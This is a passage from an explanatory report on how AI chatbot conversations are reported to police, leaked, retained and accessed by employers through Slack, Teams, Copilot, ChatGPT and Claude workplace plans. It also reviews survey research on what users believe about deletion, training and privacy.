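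False alarms would be common even with a very good classifier, because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose that 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million users are doing so in a given week, and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else. It would flag 810 real planners and about 90,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. If human reviewers then dismissed 99 per cent of the harmless cases and kept all the real ones, they would send the police 810 correct reports and 900 mistaken ones. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could be better or worse. Christakis lists an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, along with Tumbler Ridge and a shooting at Florida State University, among the episodes that show what is at stake. A mistaken report could bring armed officers to somebody who was only writing a story.

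Frequent reporting could also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts, including some whom a conversation might have calmed. This worry is reasonable, though there is little evidence on how large the effect would be.

The case for reporting is strongest when human reviewers have read a conversation, found it serious enough to ban the user and still believe that somebody may be in danger. It is much weaker when only software has flagged the chat. OpenAI's looser criteria seem right for accounts like the one in Tumbler Ridge, but they will also produce more mistaken reports. Providers could publish how many users they report each year and how many of those reports prove unfounded. Without those figures, users cannot tell how likely a dark joke is to reach the police, and legislators cannot tell whether the threshold for reporting is right.

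### Leaks

The largest leaks of ChatGPT conversations so far came from its share feature. When a user shares a chat, ChatGPT creates a web page with a copy of the chat and gives the user a link. For a short time in 2025, users could also tick a box to make the chat "discoverable". Google indexed these pages, and a researcher collected nearly 100,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*.

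OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the option to make shared chats discoverable "a short-lived experiment" to help people find useful conversations, and the company removed it. He stressed that users had to choose a chat and then tick a box. *ChatGPT leaks*, an article on the privacy site PogoWasRight, accepts that the box mentioned web searches but doubts that everybody understood what this meant. The privacy company Proton blames the share button, which is a little unfair because sharing alone did not make a chat discoverable. Still, people who want to show a colleague an answer tend to click through whatever boxes appear, so a company that expects users to type secrets into its product should probably not let them publish those secrets in two clicks.

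Removing the pages from Google did not remove every copy. A report in the AI Incident Database describes more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that no longer appeared in Google search but that anyone with the link could still open through the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes a researcher's collection of shared conversations from several assistants, also saved on the Internet Archive. The collections may overlap, so the figures should not be added together. If the employee sends a friend a link to her chat, she can delete the link later, but that won't remove copies other people have saved.

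Meta's assistant made it even easier to publish a conversation. In 2025 its app had a public feed, called Discover, where users could post their chats. In June reporters found people's medical and legal questions there, sometimes under their real names. Many of the people posting seem not to have realised that their conversations were public. Meta answered that chats were private unless the user chose to post them, and it later added a clearer warning.

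A technical fault can expose conversations that users never shared. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem.

Later that year some ChatGPT prompts turned up in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches led people to their pages. Ars Technica's *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* reports analytics consultant Jason Packer's explanation that a faulty prompt box on one ChatGPT page caused the assistant to search the web almost every time, and that some of what users typed went to Google as the search query. Owners of sites in the results could then see it. Packer believed that every prompt that used Google Search in the previous two months had been at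 risk. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had fixed a fault affecting a small number of queries.

A chat can also leak from the user's own computer. The security company Koi reports in *8 Million Users' AI Conversations Sold for Profit by "Privacy" Extensions* that browser extensions collected people's conversations with AI assistants and that the operators sold them. An extension can read a web page after the browser has decrypted it, so it sees both the prompt and the answer. Neither temporary chats nor a business contract with the provider protects against this. A free extension that promises to protect an employee's privacy may collect her chats before any retention period begins.

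## What employers can see in workplace chat and AI tools

An employer can read much of what its staff type into the tools it pays for, without a court order. How much depends on the tool, the plan and the settings. Suppose the employee with chest pains writes to a colleague on the company's chat tool, "I think he's building a case to fire me", and deletes the message nine days later. The company may still have a copy, depending on choices she probably never saw anyone make.

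### Slack

On paid plans, Slack keeps messages for as long as a company's workspace exists, unless an owner (one of the people who run the workspace) changes the setting. On the free plan, the owner chooses to keep messages for either 90 days or a year.

Slack workspace owners on paid plans have three main options. They can keep all messages and save every edit and deletion, keep all messages without tracking edits or deletions, or have Slack delete messages after a period they choose. The first two look the same to staff. When an employee deletes a message, it disappears from the conversation under either setting, but the employer still has it if the workspace tracks deletions. If the workspace tracks edits and she changes "fire me" to "manage me out", the employer has both versions.

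An Enterprise customer that Slack has approved to export all conversations can have old direct messages disappear from the app while keeping them available for export. The employer may then still have messages that the people in the conversation can no longer see. Owners can also let members choose how long to keep their own direct messages.

On every Slack plan, owners and administrators can export public channels, which anyone in the workspace can join. The rules for exporting direct messages depend on the plan, according to Slack's guide to its export tools.

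| Slack plan | How long messages last by default | How an owner can export direct messages |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 90 days or one year, as the owner chooses | By applying to Slack and showing valid legal process, members' consent, or a legal requirement or right |
| Pro | As long as the workspace exists | In the same way as on the Free plan |
| Business+ | As long as the workspace exists | With a self-serve tool, once Slack has approved access to it |
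| Enterprise | As long as the workspace exists | With a self-serve tool, once Slack has approved access, or through outside archiving software |

Slack protects employees' direct messages from their employers better on its cheaper plans. An employer on the Pro plan has to justify each request to export them. On Business+, an employer needs approval to use the export tool, but after that Slack relies on the workspace owner to have suitable employment policies and obey the law. Approved Business+ owners can schedule weekly or monthly exports, according to Slack's *Export your workspace data*. Enterprise owners can export all of one person's conversations, which a human resources department would want in a dispute with an employee. These exports also include messages people send to Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant.

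A legal hold overrides both the retention setting and the delete button. Slack's *Create and manage legal holds* describes how an Enterprise customer's legal staff choose which members' messages to preserve, and whether the hold covers all their conversations or only direct messages. From then on Slack saves everything sent in those conversations, including messages from people the hold does not name, even if somebody edits or deletes them. If the employer places a hold on the employee's account after receiving a letter from her lawyer, the hold will also preserve her colleague's replies.

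Holds don't cover conversations in Slack Connect, which links a company's workspace with those of other organisations. If someone deletes a channel, its messages are lost even under a hold. A hold also can't recover messages deleted before it began if the workspace wasn't tracking deletions.

Some employers continuously copy Slack messages to an outside archive. Salesforce, Slack's parent company, explains in its training material that these copies do not follow Slack's retention settings. A message that Slack has deleted can still turn up in a search of the archive.

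Employers that can export messages do not necessarily read them routinely. UNLV's *Slack Messages and Privacy*, written for staff at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, explains that managers and heads of department cannot automatically read direct messages, but authorised administrators may obtain them for lawsuits, security incidents and investigations of alleged policy violations. Because UNLV is a public university, a direct message about its business may also be a public record, which outsiders can request under Nevada law. Staff at most private employers are not subject to such requests.

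### Microsoft Teams and Google Chat

Microsoft Teams stores chat messages in a chat service and copies each one to a hidden folder in the mailbox of everyone in the conversation. Neither users nor ordinary administrators can open the folder directly, but compliance administrators can search it with eDiscovery tools, which find and collect records for lawsuits and investigations. The employer assigns that role and, unlike a Slack customer, doesn't have to apply to the provider for access to direct messages.

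Teams keeps messages indefinitely unless the employer sets a policy that deletes them. Employers can also require Teams to retain messages for a set period, even if users delete them. Suppose the employee's company retains chats for seven years, and she sends her message on 1 March 2026 and deletes it on 10 March. The message disappears from the app when she deletes it, but about 21 days later Microsoft moves it to a second hidden folder, called SubstrateHolds, where compliance staff can find it until at least March 2033. If she edits the message instead, Microsoft puts the original in that folder.

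A company that deletes chats after 30 days would lose the same message in early April. Even if an employer sets Teams to delete messages after one day, the shortest policy, its searches may still find them for 16 days, because the software that clears the folders runs only every few days. A legal hold on the mailbox prevents this final deletion, so the employer's lawyers can still have access to a message years after it disappears from the app.

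When someone messages a colleague at another organisation, that organisation's retention policy covers the copy in the colleague's mailbox. If one employer's policy deletes the message, it disappears from the app for both people, but the other employer may still be able to find it. Retention policies don't cover some content, such as emoji reactions and voice memos recorded on a phone.

Google Chat deletes messages after 24 hours if a conversation's history setting is off, and otherwise keeps them until someone deletes them or the employer's retention rule removes them. Administrators choose the default and can stop staff from changing it. On plans that include Google Vault, Google's retention and legal search tool, authorised staff can search and export direct messages and place holds on them to prevent deletion. An employee who can change the history setting can keep a conversation about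 her manager out of the long-term record, although the other person can still take a screenshot. Turning history off when either side expects a lawsuit could cause trouble in court.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, is a different service from the consumer Copilot. The hidden mailbox folder that Illingworth described works much like the one for Teams chats, and employers search both with Microsoft Purview.

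Closing a Copilot window doesn't delete the conversation. If the user deletes the chat, a copy in their mailbox remains searchable until the employer's retention period ends, according to Microsoft's guidance for administrators. When an employee leaves and the company deletes their account, any messages covered by a retention policy stay in an inactive mailbox that compliance staff can still search.

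Microsoft Purview's audit log records when and in which program an employee used Copilot, but not what she wrote. An investigator can retrieve the text by searching her mailbox with Purview's eDiscovery tool. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains how to run this search. The investigator selects a mailbox and can then narrow the search by date, by keyword, or to Copilot activity alone.

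The default settings make it quite likely that an investigator will find Copilot messages by accident. These messages are stored in the same mailbox as email, so a broad search returns both unless the investigator filters Copilot out. A lawyer working on an unrelated contract dispute could search an employee's mailbox for her manager's name and find that she had asked Copilot whether he was retaliating against her.

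A keyword search for one topic can also expose what an employee asked about others. With one premium option switched on, a search that matches a single Copilot prompt also collects the rest of the interaction from the 12 hours before and after it. If an investigator searches for "retaliation" and the employee asked about that at 9 p.m., the search could also return a question about chest pains from the same conversation that afternoon. A second option collects the files that Copilot referred to in its answers. Both options are sensible tools for lawyers, who need context to understand a message fairly.

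Microsoft stores Copilot's memories separately from conversations, as contact cards in another hidden part of the mailbox. Deleting a conversation does not delete a memory that came from it. Retention policies and legal holds don't apply to memories, so a memory lasts until the user or an administrator removes it. The employee could delete every question about her heart and still leave a card that mentions it, which an eDiscovery search for contacts would return. Purview also wouldn't stop her from deleting the card during a lawsuit, even if she had a legal duty to keep it.

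Pages, which are documents that people create with Copilot and then edit, are stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage service. A search or hold that covers only the mailbox misses them.

### ChatGPT at work

OpenAI sells ChatGPT to employers as Enterprise for large organisations, Edu for universities, and Business (formerly Team) for smaller companies. OpenAI's consumer terms do not apply to these accounts. Its *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* tells staff that an administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete their data, including prompts, uploaded files, answers and sign-in records. The administrator can also opt in to sharing the data with OpenAI for training.

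On Enterprise and Edu plans, employers get the text through OpenAI's compliance platform. The platform provides conversations, uploaded files, memories and user records, according to OpenAI's announcement of new tools for Enterprise customers. Employers usually connect it to software they already have for legal searches or for detecting leaks of confidential data. OpenAI lists 13 such integrations. On Enterprise, not every administrator has full access, because only a workspace owner can create the credentials for the most sensitive functions.

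The platform keeps its logs for 30 days, and employers that want them for longer have to download them continuously. If an employee deletes a chat, the company can still keep its downloaded copy for as long as it likes. Inside ChatGPT, Enterprise owners can set a retention period of 90 days or more, according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*.

An employee who leaves the company loses access to an Enterprise workspace immediately, but her chats remain under its retention policy, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. OpenAI does not let Business plan members export their chats before they leave. Her former employer could still have her account of the dispute after she has lost it.

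#### The change of May 2026

OpenAI rewrote part of its enterprise privacy page between 22 and 28 May 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI had previously promised that "only end users can view their conversations". Under the new text, workspace administrators can "view, access, export, and delete end user conversations". Administrators, instead of individual users, also control how long OpenAI keeps the chats. OpenAI added protecting its services or other people from harm as a reason to keep deleted conversations for more than 30 days.

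ConductAtlas rated the change as highly severe and described it as a transfer of power from users to administrators in enterprise accounts. It seems to be wrong about which customers were affected, because Enterprise administrators already had access. A post in *Can the ChatGPT team admin see the private chats of the employees*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an older version of the Enterprise rules that let administrators obtain a log of conversations through the compliance platform. Usercentrics' *OpenAI ChatGPT privacy policy*, a guide to the terms before the change, also says that Enterprise administrators set the retention period, while each user on the Team plan decided whether to save their own chats. The sentences that OpenAI replaced match the old Team rules.

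The best evidence for this reading is in ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline*, which quotes the new version of the same page. That version still lets OpenAI keep deleted Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers chats past 30 days only when the law requires it. Business is not on that list, so the wider exception, and probably the rest of the rewrite, must concern Business. Little changed in May for staff of large companies, but staff of small companies lost a written promise that their bosses could not read their chats.

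It is less clear whether small employers have a practical way to read employees' chats. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, updated over the summer, says that owners do not automatically see members' chats and that Business workspaces have no data export. Owners can't use the compliance platform either. They seem to have a right to read the chats but no standard feature for doing it. Employees would be unwise to rely on this, since OpenAI could add such a feature without changing its terms again.

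Few users would have noticed these changes, because OpenAI's enterprise privacy page still carried the date 8 January 2026 in mid-July, although OpenAI had edited the text in May and again in July. The July edit changed the wording from administrators "control" retention to they "can control" it. This looks more like tidying than the meaningful shift ConductAtlas considers it, because administrators who never change the setting were not exercising control before either.

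### Claude at work, and Claude inside Slack

Anthropic's main plans for employers are Team and Enterprise. A Team owner's dashboard shows who used Claude, which model they chose, how many requests they made and what it cost, according to AI Productivity, a third-party guide that draws on Anthropic's support pages. It doesn't show prompts, answers or uploaded files. To read the text, the organisation's primary owner has to request an export that includes members' conversations, which leaves an audit record. The dashboard therefore protects staff from casual snooping by a manager much better than from an employer that has decided to investigate them.

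Staff can also use Claude inside Slack, in which case both Slack and Anthropic have the conversation. Suppose an employee sends the Claude app a direct message in Slack asking whether her performance plan looks like retaliation. Slack stores the message in the company's workspace and sends the text to Anthropic, whose model writes an answer. Slack stores the answer too, and Anthropic keeps its own record of the exchange.

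Slack and Claude records have separate retention periods. If the employer deletes Slack messages after 90 days and keeps Claude conversations for a year, a message from 1 March 2026 stored in both would be deleted from Slack around 30 May but remain with Anthropic until March 2027. Deleting it in Slack would not delete Anthropic's copy, which the employee would have to delete separately in Claude. A legal hold in Slack would not preserve Anthropic's copy either, so a careful employer would have to preserve both.

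The ChatGPT app for Slack also has its own retention period, separate from Slack's. According to its entry in Slack's app directory, the customer's administrators choose how long OpenAI keeps conversations, with a minimum of 90 days, and OpenAI removes deleted conversations within another 30 days. A company that deletes Slack messages after a month could still have the same questions and answers in ChatGPT for three months.

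### Personal accounts on work devices

An employer has no contract with the provider covering an employee's personal account and no administrator who can export its chats. Signing in to a work account and a personal account in the same ChatGPT app does not merge them or move chats between them, according to OpenAI's notice about managed accounts. The main risk there is typing into the wrong account, since the two are a click apart. OpenAI advises people to check which account they are in before they start typing.

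An employer may be able to read an employee's conversations with consumer AI assistants on its own equipment. Microsoft Purview's retention policies cover consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek if the employer has set up a "collection policy" that captures content. Purview then stores the prompts and responses in a hidden folder of the employee's work mailbox, beside her work Copilot chats. Deleting a conversation from her ChatGPT history would not remove that copy, and using a temporary chat would not prevent it, because the employer's copy doesn't come from her history.

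Not every employer does this, and the cheaper methods reveal less. A company that only watches its network can usually see that she visited ChatGPT and for how long, but encryption hides what she wrote. If the company has installed its own security certificate on her laptop, it can also decrypt and inspect web traffic. Software that takes screenshots or records keystrokes captures her words whichever account she uses. An employee generally can't tell from the chat window which of these methods her employer uses.

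If an employee opens a personal ChatGPT account with her work email address, OpenAI may tell her employer that the account exists, according to a passage of its privacy policy that ConductAtlas reproduces. The employer may later claim its web domain with OpenAI, which can turn accounts with addresses on that domain into managed ones. Administrators may then gain access to the data in them, so chats she wrote earlier under the consumer terms could come under her employer's control. Using a private address from the beginning avoids this problem.

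Employers can also try to keep personal accounts off their systems. Owners of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces can stop staff from switching between ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI has instructions for blocking access to other workspaces. These controls mostly protect the company, which doesn't want its trade secrets in an account it cannot search. Staff may end up asking private questions on their work accounts if they have no other convenient way to ask them.

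The safest ordinary choice is a personal account, under a private email address, on the employee's own phone and off the office network. Employer-installed management software on the phone may reduce that privacy. Even without such software, the employer's lawyers could ask for the chats in a lawsuit.

### What AI meeting notes add

Until recently, most of what people said in meetings left no record except somebody's notes. Transcription turns speech into text that an employer can search years later. If a manager makes an ill-judged remark about an employee's health in a transcribed video call, that remark and the employee's angry reply may be as easy to find as an email.

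Microsoft's software stores the records of one meeting in several places. Teams transcripts do not follow the retention policy for Teams chats because Microsoft treats them as files. Transcripts of meetings held outside a channel follow the policy for the organiser's OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage service. A company that deletes chats after 30 days may unintentionally keep transcripts for much longer.

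Teams also has an AI agent called Facilitator, which takes notes in scheduled private meetings, summarises decisions and assigns tasks. The post on Copilot data by davidrobbins lists where each product of its work ends up:

| What Facilitator produces | Where Microsoft keeps it | Which retention policy applies |
|---|---|---|
| Messages exchanged with it in the meeting chat | Hidden folder in every attendee's mailbox | Teams chats |
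| Meeting notes | OneDrive of the person who started Facilitator | OneDrive |
| Tasks for a named person | That person's mailbox | Exchange mailboxes, for tasks with an end date |

If the manager starts Facilitator in a one-to-one meeting about the performance plan, the notes will be in his storage, and they will stay there even if the employee deletes her own messages from the meeting chat. The notes are an AI summary, which may leave out a qualification or attribute a remark to the wrong person, and a reader who wasn't in the meeting has little reason to doubt it. A full transcript is therefore better evidence, though it can contain errors too.

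The record can also help the employee. If the manager says that he started the performance plan because of her complaint in the spring, a transcript would be far stronger evidence than her memory. Employers that turn on automatic notes for everyone create evidence against their managers as well as their staff.

ChatGPT has a similar feature, called record mode, for transcribing meetings. OpenAI has a help page for Enterprise customers on finding these transcripts through its compliance platform. An employer can therefore read what employees said in a meeting even if they never opened ChatGPT.

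### Whether anyone tells the user

Slack, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic do not promise to alert a user when an administrator opens one of the user's chats. Slack leaves it to the employer to notify users, and says laws and company policies may require this. Slack's instructions for creating a legal hold don't include a step for notifying the people it covers, although the employer's lawyers will often tell them separately to keep their records. Copilot's retention policies work "silently in the background", according to Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses*.

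When OpenAI sets up a managed account, it gives staff a general notice that an administrator may have access, but it doesn't tell them when someone uses that access. OpenAI logs every request to its compliance platform for its own security and compliance purposes. Such logs can deter administrators from snooping, because a colleague may check them, but employees can't normally see the logs about their own chats.

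Slack's workspace settings page shows members who the owners are, how long the workspace keeps messages and which export options it has, according to Slack's privacy guide. An employee can check it before she writes to a colleague about her manager. If the page lists exports of direct messages, she should assume that human resources could read hers.

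## What users assume, compared with what is stored

Many people distrust AI companies but still expect the delete button to work immediately. About half of US adults use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that 71 per cent of people in Pew's polling agreed that AI would make personal data less secure. A CNN poll released the same day found that 69 per cent trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users, according to Good Morning America.

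People confide in chatbots anyway. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32 per cent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in a high number, but smaller academic studies describe the same habit.

### Privacy as an appropriate flow of information

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity helps explain how people can confide in a service they distrust. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Any flow has five features: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions under which the information moves, such as confidentiality or consent (the "transmission principle").

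If the employee tells a cardiologist about her chest pains, the cardiologist may discuss them with another doctor treating her. If the clinic tells her manager the same thing, it breaks the norms of medicine, even though she first disclosed it willingly. AI assistants have no long-established norms of their own. She might treat one like a doctor, a diary or a search engine, and she would expect a different degree of secrecy in each case.

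*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, the 2025 survey that found that people ask ChatGPT legal questions, used this theory to test when sharing a chat seems acceptable. Its 300 participants were American ChatGPT users, and a higher share of them were men, Democrats and graduates than in the country as a whole. Of these participants, 82 per cent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered chats more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages or phone calls. They also doubted that their chats would stay private, rating their agreement with that statement at an average of 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement).

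The researchers then showed each person 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT history. Seven details varied at random: who received the chats, in which country, for what purpose, which conversations they got, whether the user knew or consented, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether they contained identifying details. Participants disliked most of the scenarios and rated them 38 out of 100 for appropriateness on average.

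Only the last three details made a detectable difference. Failing to tell users lowered the rating by about four points, leaving in identifying details lowered it by two, and not anonymising the chats lowered it by just over one. Telling people that someone had collected their data was rated about as highly as asking them first. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency.

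This last result fits poorly with contextual integrity, under which the recipient should matter a great deal. The paper suggests that people may object to sharing no matter who receives the data. Alternatively, participants may have tired after 30 near-identical paragraphs, since even the details that did matter changed the ratings very little. People who talk about their own chats do seem to care who gets them. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 interviews with 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom worried about their chats reaching employers, insurers or other outsiders.

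The 2025 survey also asked what people would give up for a premium chatbot subscription worth $200 a month. On the same scale, average willingness was 25 for access to their email, 27 for their device, 37 for their search history and 61 for their chat history. Chat history was the only one of the four that participants were willing, on average, to trade, perhaps because they saw little loss in sharing conversations the provider already has.

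### Confiding in a chat that feels private

*Engagement-Optimized Care* interviewed 18 Americans who already used chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, and followed some of them for up to six months. Participants often said they told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the chat felt private and free of judgement. Most had started with ordinary tasks and drifted into personal subjects, sometimes without noticing. An employee could easily do the same, asking for help with an email to her manager in January and describing her chest pains in March.

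A chat can feel private because nobody in it will be shocked, but that has little to do with who can read it later. Seven of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed went further and believed that HIPAA or similar health rules protected their conversations. One interviewee, who had signed confidentiality papers with every therapist she had seen, assumed that ChatGPT's terms included something equivalent. Seventeen of the 21 had only vague ideas of how companies stored or used what they wrote.

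Knowing more did not reliably make people more careful. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, participants who understood companies' data practices well were not consistently more worried or more protective than the others. The study's 18 volunteers are too few to measure such a relationship, but a larger British survey is consistent with this result. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 users, of whom 61 knew they could opt out of model training and only 15 had done so.

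One reason is that knowing what is stored gives users few options. They can use only the controls the provider offers, and they have to trust that those controls work. Several participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* chose Claude because of the privacy protections Anthropic promised at the time. Companies revise such promises, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it introduced training copies kept for five years, so people who choose an assistant for its privacy policy have to keep checking it.

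### What people expect the controls to do

Malki and colleagues showed participants mock-ups of three common settings and asked what each one would do. Of the participants, 76 per cent expected the company to erase deleted chat history immediately and permanently, and another 12 per cent expected this within days. OpenAI and Anthropic normally take up to 30 days. Being wrong by a few weeks is fairly harmless for most people, but it is worse not to know about the exceptions, such as chats flagged by safety software. Only 5 per cent thought the company would never permanently delete their history.

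More people misunderstood what opting out of training does. 54 per cent correctly said that the company would stop using their future chats but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36 per cent thought the model would also forget what it had already learned, and 10 per cent thought the setting did nothing.

Two British surveys found different levels of awareness that companies train on chats. Three-quarters of Malki and colleagues' participants had heard of it. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people who used such agents at least weekly and found that only 36 per cent knew, 54 per cent did not, and the rest did not believe it happened. Malki and colleagues defined model training at the start of their survey, which may have led some people to recognise an idea they would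 not have thought of themselves. Grosse and Ebert collected their answers in mid-2024, so awareness may have grown since. Their lower figure is probably closer to the share of people who had training in mind when they typed.

Even users who know that companies train AI on chats may not realise that people can read them. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 91 per cent thought it possible for a company's staff to read users' chats, but only 40 per cent had heard of it happening. Fewer than half had heard of authorities using chats as evidence in a criminal investigation.

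Users seem to trust deletion more than other controls. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that deletion controls outperformed training opt-outs, memory switches and anonymous chat on all three of its measures. Some participants doubted that switching off training really stopped it. Deleting a chat at least has a visible effect, but users only see the chat disappear from their own screen. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), one participant asked for independent checks that companies delete conversations when they promise to, since users can't check this from the app.

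### What the policies tell them

Users could learn all this from privacy policies, but 13 of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed never read them. Among Malki and colleagues' participants, 24 per cent said they had read one, though people tend to overstate such things.

AI companies' privacy policies are long and hard to read. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of these policies, along with 115 supporting documents, up to August 2025. The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54 per cent more than the average for general software in 2019. By a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences, the typical policy in 2025 required nearly 16 years of schooling, up from just under 15 in 2023. About three-quarters of sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might"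 or "sometimes", a slightly smaller share than in 2023.

Counting vague words and measuring length are crude ways to judge a privacy policy. "We may share your data if a court orders it" contains the vague word "may" but is clear. A policy can also be long because it discloses more. OpenAI's would be shorter without the disclosures and controls on training it added after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. Comparing successive versions of a policy is more revealing, because it shows companies softening particular promises. The French company Mistral, for example, once said it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material and later changed this to "good practices".

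Users who read a company's main privacy policy could still miss important facts about how it handles their chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford analysis of six American developers, found that nearly all of them left some practices out of the main policy and described them elsewhere. The researchers needed six documents to work out what OpenAI did with chats. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. They found no clear way to opt out of training at Amazon or Meta. Four of the six companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats, though Google did so only if the teenager agreed.

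These findings describe policies as of May 2025, except for a later update on Anthropic, and several companies have revised their policies since. The researchers' point about defaults will hold for longer. If only 7 per cent of users opt out of training, as in Malki and colleagues' survey, the company's default setting determines whether it trains on nearly everyone else's conversations.

Instead of reading the documents, the employee could ask the assistant what happens to her messages. Tao and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced AI tools that answer questions about their policies, but they did not test the answers. There seems to be very little research on whether assistants describe their own data handling correctly. An assistant that relies on old training data could easily get it wrong. For example, it might tell someone with a ChatGPT Business account that only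 she can view her conversations, which OpenAI stopped promising in May 2026.

### What employees believe

Evidence about workplace tools is also thin. Of Grosse and Ebert's 906 participants, 601 used AI assistants at work, and they were somewhat more careful there. At work, 22 per cent always removed or changed sensitive details before sending a prompt, and 19 per cent never did. Among those who used assistants in their leisure time, the figures were 13 and 26 per cent. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may not think of a question about depression as sensitive data.

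This extra care may have little to do with concern about the employer. An employee may carefully delete a client's name from a prompt to protect the client and the company from the AI provider, then use the same work account to ask whether her performance plan is retaliation. Grosse and Ebert did not report whether people thought their employer could read their chats. They cite a 2023 interview study in which employees were generally aware of the risks of AI assistants but had misconceptions about them, and mostly worked for organisations without formal policies.

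There seems to be no good survey of what employees believe about direct messages in Slack or Teams. Some probably know that their company can obtain these messages, but the software does little to inform those who don't.

### Do people who keep confiding not mind?

People tell researchers that they value privacy, but they also tell chatbots about their marriages. A sceptic could reasonably treat their behaviour as the better evidence and conclude that they do not mind very much. In the lawsuit over trackers, OpenAI similarly argues that people who accept its terms and type their prompts have consented.

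Some people don't mind others using or seeing their data. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 74 per cent of respondents were unconcerned or only slightly concerned about companies training on chats. In interviews by Kwesi and colleagues, five participants were happy to share their struggles because this might help others, and another thought anyone who got into his data would find it disappointing.

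But Malki and colleagues' participants were much more worried about hackers, with 63 per cent quite or very concerned about a leaked database. Contextual integrity accounts for this, because a person can accept one recipient of their chats and object to another. The employee might be glad for her questions to improve the next version of Claude and horrified if her manager read them.

Consent also requires some understanding of the arrangement. The interviewees who thought health law protected their chats had accepted a confidential conversation, which is not what they were getting. Their continued use is little evidence of whether they would accept the real arrangement.

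People may also keep using these tools because they have no better option. About half of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees said professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* had given up on therapy because she could not afford even a reduced rate, and the paper argues that continued use should not count as trust or acceptance. Five of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees thought trying to protect their privacy was pointless, and one said he "might as well jump on the bandwagon".

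Better information seems to change some people's minds. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a study that added a privacy panel to a chatbot and had participants remove personal details from their prompts. Seven participants said the study had made them think more about privacy and become more cautious. This is weak evidence of lasting change, because people often promise to be careful at the end of such studies. Still, one of the seven had "never really thought of it before", so that person could hardly have accepted the risk.

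The sceptic is therefore partly right about training, which many users know about and tolerate. The sceptic's argument is much weaker for uses that people have never heard of, and it fails for people who are mistaken about the law or have no affordable alternative.

### Common assumptions and actual practice

The table compares some common assumptions with what companies do. Researchers have measured only some of these beliefs.

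| Assumption | How many people hold it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted means gone | 76% of Malki and colleagues' participants expected immediate, permanent deletion | ChatGPT and Claude chats disappear from view at once and normally from the servers within 30 days. Flagged or de-identified copies can last for years. |
| Opting out makes the model forget | 36% of the same participants | Opting out covers future training. Existing models keep what they have learned. |
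| Nobody at the company reads chats | Not measured directly, but only 40% of the same participants had heard of staff reading them | Staff and contractors read some chats, for safety and to improve models. |
| Health rules protect what I say | 7 of Kwesi and colleagues' 21 interviewees | HIPAA does not cover conversations with general chatbots. |
| Temporary means unrecorded | Not measured | OpenAI can keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. |
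| Paying buys privacy | Not measured | ChatGPT Plus and Pro are consumer accounts, so users still have to opt out of training. Business accounts are exempt by default, but the employer may have access to the chats. |
| A direct message is between two people | Not measured | The employer may be able to export it, depending on the plan and settings, and may still have it after the sender deletes it. |

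## Employees' privacy rights against their employer

Employers can technically read much of what staff write at work, but American and European courts differ on when the law allows it. American courts usually ask whether the employee could reasonably expect privacy, and an employer can often remove that expectation by announcing that it may read everything. European courts also ask why the employer needed to read the messages.

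### Public employees in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It therefore protects employees of a city or a state hospital from such searches by their employer, but not employees of a private company.

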